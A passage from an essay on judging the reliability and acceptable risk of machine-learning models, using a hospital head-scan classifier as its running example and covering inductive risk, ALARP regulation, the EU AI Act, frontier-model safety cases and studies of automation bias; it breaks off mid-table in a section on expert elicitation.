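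The objection to Brodie's wording is therefore valid, but more evidence is still needed. That evidence can come from any field, as long as it could reveal an error that the model shares with its data. The University of Michigan's test of the sepsis model was ordinary data analysis, but the researchers used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, so they were able to discover that Epic's was a poor guide. Operations and later scans could likewise reveal bleeds that the hospital's radiologists overlooked.

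### Whether science is certain

In a 2024 paper, Brodie describes knowledge from natural science as certain, universal and fully understood, and the results of data science as uncertain, local and inscrutable. He writes that scientists do an experiment once to establish a result and again to confirm it, after which the experiment "need never be repeated".

Evidence from other sciences cannot make a model's results certain, because no empirical science can prove the absence of risk. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past sunrises guarantees another one tomorrow. Any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that they are alike, and past observations cannot prove that assumption without relying on it. Scientists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before they found conditions in which the laws fail.

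Brodie's example is the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists at the CERN laboratory found in 2012 after decades of work. He gives its mass as 125.35 GeV, plus or minus 0.15. The measurement is extremely good, but it still has a margin of error, as a data science result should.

*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) uses Hume's point to reject the idea that machine learning is a new kind of knowledge. Reasoning from a limited set of observations to a general conclusion always requires background assumptions. Machine learning reasons this way, so it requires such assumptions too, whether or not anyone states them. Andrews supports this with the "no free lunch" theorems for learning, which are closely related to the theorem behind Brodie's conjecture. They imply that a learning method can do better than others only if its built-in assumptions suit the world it is used in.

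AlphaFold shows how much knowledge can go into a model at the start. Its designers used the fact that when one amino acid in a protein changes during evolution, others that touch it tend to change too. They also penalized the model during training for predicting impossible angles between atoms.

Andrews contrasts this with a popular method for studying which genes are active in single cells. Software compresses measurements of thousands of genes into a flat, coloured map, and researchers look for groups of cells on it. Advocates praise the method because it relies little on human ideas. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a simple, known shape. The map obscured the shape and showed groups that did not exist.

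Andrews therefore supports Brodie's view that people must bring in knowledge from elsewhere, because data alone never justify a conclusion. But this is true of all empirical research, which undermines Brodie's view that the need for outside knowledge separates data science from physics.

Brodie is less committed to the contrast between the certainty of science and the uncertainty of data science than his strongest sentences suggest. He acknowledges in a footnote that Hume disputed this kind of reasoning, and he also says that the uncertainty of data science may reflect reality better than the "perceived certainty" of science. His argument needs only the weaker claim that scientists have better grounds for trusting a well-tested theory than for trusting a typical neural network.

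### Why statistics may not be enough

Scorzato (2024) defends a claim of this kind in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*. Scorzato agrees that traditional science offers no assumption-free guarantees, and that scientific theories and neural networks are open to mostly the same kinds of error, with differences of degree.

The argument starts from two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from sources whose pattern of variation is known, such as which scans happen to end up in a random sample. The 3/*n* rule deals with this kind. Systematic uncertainty comes from everything else, including wrong labels, a biased selection of patients and a model that does not fit the phenomenon. Estimating it requires further assumptions, such as how many bleeds the radiologists overlook.

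More data do not remove the need for assumptions, because infinitely many models fit any set of data, and whatever prediction someone names, some of these models make it. Counting a model's successes on new cases also relies on an assumption, that future cases will be like the tested ones. Scorzato concludes that assessing a model's reliability requires judging the assumptions behind it as well as using statistics.

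Since nobody can fully test those assumptions, Scorzato proposes judging them by their simplicity. A good scientific theory covers a wide range of phenomena with few assumptions, and quantities such as the charge of an electron must have the same value in every experiment. Scientists can also usually state where a theory applies in terms of things they can measure. A neural network may have billions of parameters, and developers who retrain it for another hospital do not usually require the new values to agree with the old ones. Nobody can list which details of its training matter, so people who use the network on new cases do not know exactly what they are assuming.

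This explains well why a physicist can be more confident than a developer about a new case, even if their past success rates are equal. But simplicity is an uncertain guide to truth. "Asthma lowers the risk of death" is a very simple rule, and it fitted the data. Scorzato could reply that a rule must be judged with the rest of medicine, which contradicts this one. That seems right, but then confidence in a rule depends more on its agreement with independent knowledge than on its simplicity. Scorzato also accepts that complexity is no reason to reject a network when no simpler model does the same job, and that reliability matters less when people can check each result separately, as with many of AlphaFold's predictions.

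### Relying on a track record

Reliabilists take the opposite view. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight without knowing how it works. Alex John London made a similar case for medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain.

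Medical history strongly supports this view, because convincing explanations have misled doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death. When researchers finally tested this treatment in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. The mechanism was plausible and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but the record of deaths and survivals was better evidence than the explanation.

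However, the pneumonia networks also had a good record. They predicted deaths more accurately than the other models, on patients outside their training data, and they could still have led a hospital to send the wrong people home. Their record showed how well they predicted outcomes under existing care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen if it acted on the predictions. MASAI measured the effects of acting on predictions in breast screening. If reliabilists require a record of outcomes from actual use, the asthma case is no objection to their view.

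Judging a process by its track record requires deciding which record counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it closely resembles the reference class problem. The process that cleared a patient's scan can be described as "this classifier on all scans", "this classifier on blurred scans" or "this classifier on blurred scans of patients over 80", and it may be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. Choosing the right description takes knowledge of which differences between cases affect the result.

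Goldman's theory also allows a belief to be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. This may be a good account of eyesight, but a hospital deciding whether to use a classifier needs evidence beforehand that it is reliable. Part of that evidence can be the classifier's past performance, but the rest has to support the assumption that this performance will continue, and Scorzato's point holds for that part.

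The hospital could run its classifier for a year while radiologists keep reading every scan, and follow up the patients whose scans the classifier would have cleared. This would put nobody at additional risk, and it would produce a record of missed bleeds without anyone having to explain how the classifier works. To learn how patients fare once doctors rely on the classifier, the hospital would need a trial. Before the hospital relied on either result in the following year, an engineer or a doctor would have to judge whether anything that matters had changed.

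## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose the hospital has followed up a year of scans and is satisfied that its classifier misses about one bleed in a thousand. It knows how a late diagnosis harms patients and that clearing normal scans early lets doctors treat other patients sooner. It still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

In the earlier notation, the hospital has to choose the limit *t* that *p* × *s* may not exceed. Follow-up studies can measure *p* and show what happens to patients whose bleeds the classifier missed. No study can measure *t*, because people set it, and two hospitals that agree on every fact about the classifier could still decide differently. A survey could show what risk patients say they would accept, but not whether the hospital should follow the majority, the most cautious patients or those who gain most from faster treatment.

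### Inductive risk

Values also affect how much evidence people should demand before they accept a factual claim. Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to weigh this risk as part of their work:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain.
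3. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner argued that we need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Similarly, the hospital's classifier passed its test at 95% confidence but would need more scans to pass at 99%, and the results do not determine which level to require. The hospital has good reason to insist on 99% if nobody will look at a cleared scan until the next morning, but 95% may be enough if a radiologist reads every cleared scan within the hour.

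Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, applies the argument to trained models by comparing two image classifiers. One is meant to detect skin cancer from photographs of moles, and the other to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces. The models are about equally inscrutable, but doctors have independent evidence that the look of a mole is a sign of cancer. The link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that the second model needs more outside evidence, and that higher stakes also require a better understanding of how a model reaches its results. If that is right, no single standard of explanation can suit every use, and Brodie's demand for a "plausible" explanation leaves the standard open.

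### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and the people who act on it can weigh the consequences. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions. For example, a batch of vaccine being tested for live virus might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of evidence suits both uses. On this view, the classifier should output a 3% chance of a bleed, and the doctor should decide what to do.

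Rudner had expected this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. Jeffrey's answer seems fair to me: having a degree of belief does not mean accepting a hypothesis about that degree.

Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer in 2000, arguing that scientists make uncertain choices long before they calculate a probability, and that each choice makes some errors more likely than others. In her example, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Somebody has to classify the doubtful slides before anyone can estimate the cancer risk. Counting them as tumours may exaggerate the danger, and not counting them may hide it.

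Sullivan describes a similar choice in a study of racial bias in American police stops. The records listed each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that asking the drivers, or having someone else judge from their licence photographs, might produce fewer errors. Each method could lead to a different estimate of bias.

The hospital's 3% also depends on such choices. If the radiologists who labelled the old scans counted every faint shadow as a bleed because they thought missing a bleed was the worse mistake, the classifier will give higher scores than if they had ignored the shadows. The doctor who receives the 3% may not know that it already reflects the radiologists' view of which error is worse.

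Jeffrey's proposal is still good advice for the final step, because it lets the people responsible for a decision apply their own values. The hospital can also reduce the influence of the labels by checking the scores against bleeds that surgeons or later scans have confirmed. But someone must decide how many checks are enough, and that decision carries inductive risk too.

### The decision threshold

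Once the doctor has a probability, she can calculate when to act on it. Let *p* now be the chance that a patient has a bleed, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss, each compared with the right decision for that patient. Harm can include pain, delay, death and financial cost.

If she follows up the patient, she makes a mistake only if there is no bleed, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If she sends the patient home, she makes a mistake only if there is a bleed, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. The two are equal when

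(1 − *p*) × *F* = *p* × *M*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold

*p*\* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Following up has the lower expected loss when the probability is above *p*\*. This threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, if it is 19 times as bad.

A patient with a 3% risk should therefore have a follow-up under the first judgement and go home under the second. Among 100 such patients, about three have a bleed. Sending them all home would miss those three, and following them all up would produce 97 false alarms. Three misses are as bad as 297 false alarms if the ratio is 99, but only as bad as 57 if it is 19.

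The threshold also determines whether disagreement between models matters. In the earlier example, model B put the risk for older patients who take no blood thinners at 18%, and model C put it at 2%. With a threshold of 1%, the doctor follows up these patients whichever model she uses. With a threshold of 5%, she follows them up if she uses model B and sends them home if she uses model C.

Researchers cannot tell from the scans whether the ratio should be 19 or 99. They can measure how much disability a late diagnosis causes and how much a second scan costs, but comparing the two requires a judgement about what matters to people. Using the formula also means accepting that enough small harms can outweigh a death, which some people reject.

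### As low as reasonably practicable

Regulators have to make such judgements for whole industries. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three kinds of rule. A utility-based rule compares costs and benefits, as the threshold formula does, but sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. An equity-based rule sets such a limit, though regulators may base it on unrealistic worst cases. A technology-based rule requires the best available protection whatever it costs, so furniture makers might have to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

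HSE combines the three. It treats the highest risks as unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. The lowest risks are those that people regard as trivial. People may tolerate the risks in between for their benefits, if those responsible assess the risks properly, review them periodically and keep them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

HSE's upper limit on a person's yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk in the wider interest of society. Actual risks are usually much lower. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work. HSE attributes these limits to deliberation and negotiation that reflect people's values, rather than to scientific findings, and expects them to differ between societies and between peace and war.

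A low risk of death is not always acceptable. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities. The historic risk of death was low, and regulators normally reserve licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. But the public expected an especially high standard of care from organisations that take young people on such trips.

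For risks in the middle region, the main question is how much more effort to put into reducing them. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its test for this from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

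The test favours safety, because the employer has to show that a measure is not worth taking. A measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than the monetary value of its benefits. HSE has no formula for "grossly". Its nuclear inspectors started from a rule of thumb that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor was two if the risk was low and ten if it was high.

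Suppose a second reading of every cleared scan would cost £400,000 a year and prevent harm valued at £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. Under the rule of thumb for the public, the hospital would have to pay for the second reading if the risk was high, but not if it was low.

Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice instead of doing such calculations. A new technology may have no established practice, so people have to work from first principles, weighing the risk against the cost of reducing it.

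### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not set a numerical limit for acceptable residual risk either. The European Commission's current text of Article 9 requires a judgement about each hazard and another about the high-risk system as a whole. The overall judgement matters because many small risks can add up to a large one.

The article limits the judgement by requiring the provider, usually the developer, to eliminate or reduce the risks it identifies as far as technically feasible through design and development. The provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds defined in advance, which makes it harder to change them after a bad result. But the article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

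"As far as technically feasible" sounds stricter than "reasonably practicable" because it does not mention cost. How much stricter it is in practice will depend on how regulators and courts read the rest of the article. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using established principles of risk regulation, including ALARP, to interpret "acceptable" residual risk in the Act.

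These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them without changing the wording of Article 9. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding whom to hire, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The head-scan classifier would probably be in this second group.

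Two further provisions could affect the classifier. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The duties generally will not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

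A separate voluntary code covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk. For the most serious kinds of risk, the criteria must include measurable capability levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. Developers add a safety margin, partly because tests may not reveal everything a model can do. They then explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation.

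### Who decides and who bears the risk

In the British and European systems, the organisation that creates a risk is usually the first to judge it. A British employer has to convince inspectors that further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. Article 9 does not specify who judges the residual risk, but Article 16, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirements. A developer that follows the voluntary code writes its own criteria and decides whether its model meets them.

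This arrangement is practical because the developer usually knows the system best, but the danger is that other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose the hospital pays for every unnecessary follow-up but only for part of the harm from a missed bleed. Counting only its own costs, it might treat a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while its patients would treat it as 99 times as bad. The hospital would then send home patients with a 3% risk who would have wanted another scan.

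Rules can partly correct this. The ALARP test puts the burden of proof on the organisation that would save money by doing less. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act help the hospital make its own judgement. The provider must tell the hospital how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups, and the hospital's staff must be able to disregard the system's output. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. But none of these articles gives patients a say in what counts as acceptable.

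Outside review requires enough qualified people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's code supported a proposal to enlarge the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also suggested recruiting technical experts by paying them well above normal government salaries.

### A safety case for a frontier model

An organisation can make its judgement easier to review by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a published template for a frontier model's safety case about cyberattacks. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models.

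The template makes an *inability* argument, which holds that the model is not capable of causing the harm. Once a model has the dangerous ability, its developer needs a different argument. A *control* argument holds that safeguards prevent the model from causing the harm, and a *trustworthiness* argument holds that the model will not cause it even though it could. An inability case has four main parts:

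1. **The claim.** Here it is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".
2. **The argument.** The template divides the claim into two smaller ones. The first is that the model would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Developers divide these again until they reach claims that evidence can support directly.
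3. **The evidence.** This might include tests in which security experts use the model to try to break into computer systems.
4. **The recorded doubts.** Safety engineers call these *defeaters*. One might be that attackers could have better tools than the testers. The developer can answer a doubt with more evidence, change the system or the argument, or record it as a remaining risk.

The second of the smaller claims, that there is "no risk" of new kinds of attack, is stronger than it needs to be. Brodie rightly says that nobody can prove a statement like this, and the main claim requires only that the risk is not unacceptable. Barrett and colleagues discuss a weaker kind of claim, for example that the probability of damage above a stated amount is below a stated limit. A developer can usually be more confident in a claim like that.

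### How confident the developer can be

Confidence in a safety case is the probability that its argument adequately supports its main claim, which is different from the risk the case describes. Barrett and colleagues compare it with confidence in a weather forecast. If records show that a forecaster's predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in such a prediction.

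They calculated this for a small part of the cyberattack case with seven components, all of which have to hold. One method multiplies the confidence in each component, assuming that they are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Applied to seven equally certain components, the methods give these results:

| Confidence in each component | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
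|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Overall confidence of 95% therefore requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 70 components, the requirement rises to about 99.93% each. Barrett and colleagues expect such levels to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, such as what attackers will do with a model.

Supporting a claim with two separate arguments, either of which is enough on its own, could help. If each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. But this calculation assumes that the arguments fail independently, and the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed how risky that assumption can be.

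The calculation also needs a probability for each component, but many components have no record of similar cases from which to estimate one. One option is the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, compare their reasons and revise. Barrett and colleagues used language models in place of the experts, so that others could repeat the process and read the reasoning. This makes the estimates easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

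They found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence, but trying to can improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. They leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence needed for catastrophic risks. Even with a reliable figure, someone would still have to decide how much confidence is enough. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so its developers have to decide for themselves.

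### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who write a safety case, which is meant to show that a system is safe, may notice the evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. She recommended that engineers look for ways the system could cause harm instead of trying to prove that it is safe.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

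Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning people, including some from outside the company, to find flaws in the case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They also propose prioritizing doubts by how much each could weaken the case, how likely it is to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve. Outside critics can help only if they see the evidence and can report what they find. A developer under pressure may still put off the doubts that take the most work.

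A safety case can also survive criticism even if the person who approves it doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that this is becoming more likely as developers work faster and use AI to write their documents. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but an AI model can produce a coherent case that nobody understands.

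Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write down their own understanding of the safety case, including what they do not grasp and whether it matters. Others would then test whether the decision-makers can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, someone could ask the hospital's director how a new scanner would affect the miss rate, and which part of the safety case would then no longer hold. They worked through the method for an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and designed tests for its decision-makers. Nobody has taken these tests yet, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish real understanding from a rehearsed answer.

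## How well people judge model results

Brodie leaves the final decision to people, so his argument depends on how well they judge. At the hospital, a radiologist who sees the label "no bleed" on a scan has a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. The director who approves the classifier has months to decide, with expert advice and perhaps a safety case to read, but may not find out for years whether the decision was right.

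### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Omissions are the greater concern for the hospital, because its classifier is most dangerous when it clears a patient who has a bleed.

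The clearest estimate in the review comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience therefore gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions. The experiment does not show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in practice, because no hospital would knowingly use a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

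Some of this may be deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave people advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

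Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Doctors trained in AI judged six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which they were free to reject. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average and the others 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial does not show how the doctors would have done without it.

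Evidence from real practice is less alarming. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but could not tell these notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though the comparison could easily miss an occasional wrong assessment that a doctor accepted. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, so any automation bias did not cancel the benefit.

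### Looking for rare errors

The better a classifier is, the harder it is for people to check. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have bleeds, and the classifier misses one. A radiologist who rereads the cleared scans may have to go through about 9,000 to find it.

How much this check adds depends on how many of the missed bleeds she finds. If she finds 95% of all bleeds when she reads alone, and her errors are independent of the classifier's, the two together miss

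0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or one bleed in 20,000. But suppose that the label "no bleed" makes her less attentive, and that the bleeds the classifier misses are also hard for people to see. If she finds only 20% of them, the two together miss 0.001 × 0.8, or one bleed in 1,250, which is hardly better than the classifier alone.

The hospital would need years of ordinary records to find out which figure is right. It could find out sooner by mixing in old scans with confirmed bleeds, labelling them as cleared and counting how many she finds. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If the hospital planted 60 bleeds and she found them all, the 3/*n* rule would put her miss rate on such scans below about 5%. The planted bleeds would have to resemble those the classifier misses, so the best choice would be scans it has got wrong.

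### Explanations and reliance

Brodie wants people to use an explanation to check that a model carried out the intended analysis. Jabbour and colleagues tested something close to this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw nine written cases with chest X-rays. Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure the clinician's own accuracy. Six came with AI predictions, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some of the models were deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see explanations of the predictions, which were pictures showing which parts of the X-ray the model relied on.

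The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. The ordinary models raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them.

The pictures for the biased models highlighted areas of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions, but the pictures made almost no difference. A faithful explanation can therefore reveal a serious fault and still not protect patients. The study was an online survey, and clinicians with more training in reading such pictures might do better.

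Explanations also added little in a smaller study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. According to the literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, AI predictions raised the surgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding coloured maps to explain the predictions brought it to 88.5%, a further gain small enough to be due to chance.

Written explanations look more promising. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists, randomly assigned to four groups, diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three each received a different form of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The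 radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

Some of this advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it listed possible diagnoses, the first was right in 65%. The reasoning still helped after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for these differences in accuracy, but they found no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That comparison leaves out cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

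Step-by-step reasoning did not make bad advice easier to reject. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% with a single diagnosis. With a list of alternative diagnoses, they followed its first suggestion 80% of the time. They may have trusted the list because it looks like careful medical practice.

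### Citations that seem to support an answer

An AI system can also cite sources for its answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 46 doctors working in dermatology, who answered 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer of a system called CORA, with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

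The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table shows what happened when the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: doctor changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

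Relying on the citations was reasonable on average. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer about two-thirds of the time. These figures come from only 23 decisions, and the researchers did not randomise which answers had convincing citations. Doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support.

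The counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors did better with CORA than alone, but they would have done better still by always accepting its answer. Other trials show a similar pattern. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026) found that AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the combination did not clearly beat the AI alone.

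These trials use cases that someone has already written up. In a real consultation, somebody has to examine the patient and decide what to ask, and a doctor may notice something that never reaches the model. The results are still evidence against the assumption that adding a human judge always makes a system safer.

### When checking is easy

*Trusting the Tool* cites research that helps explain the mixed results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

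When software labels a scan "bleed" and marks the area with a coloured spot, the radiologist can look at the spot and see whether there is blood. A "no bleed" label has no spot to check, so she has to read the whole scan, as she would have done without the software. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with missed bleeds, the error the hospital most needs to catch.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study had already written down their own answers. It also takes time, and if radiologists at the hospital had to read every scan before seeing its label, the classifier could no longer help them decide which to read first.

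### Rules that require human oversight

Many laws require a person to oversee a model in case it is faulty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can disregard the output and remain aware of automation bias. The trial in Pakistan suggests that being aware of the bias and free to disregard the output is not enough.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt systems that would otherwise be hard to defend. An agency can answer complaints about a flawed algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

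Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the people overseeing the algorithm can do their job. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

A weak check is better than none only if the hospital would have used the classifier anyway. In the example above, a radiologist who finds 20% of the missed bleeds prevents some harm. But if the hospital approved the classifier because it expected her to find 95%, patients may be worse off than if nobody had promised a check. A test with planted scans could have prevented that mistaken approval.

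### Scoring experts before relying on them

Approving a system takes a different kind of judgement, because the director has to predict, for example, what the miss rate will be after the hospital buys new scanners. Engineers and doctors can offer estimates, but the director needs to know whose to trust.

Structured expert elicitation is a set of methods for collecting and combining such estimates. The best-known method that scores the experts is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed. It has five steps:

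1. Analysts write questions from the experts' own field to which they know the answers and the experts do not. For the hospital, these might be about how much the miss rates of other classifiers changed when other hospitals replaced their scanners.
2. For each quantity, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of lying below them.
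3. The analysts score how well these probabilities match the true answers.
4. They multiply this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, which gives the expert's weight. An expert whose score in step 3 is too low gets no weight.
5. They use the weights to average the experts' estimates for the question that matters.

With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Let *s* be the share of answers that fall in each interval and *p* the expected share. Cooke measures the mismatch by

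2 × 20 × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and converts it into the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the score.

| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Mismatch | Score |
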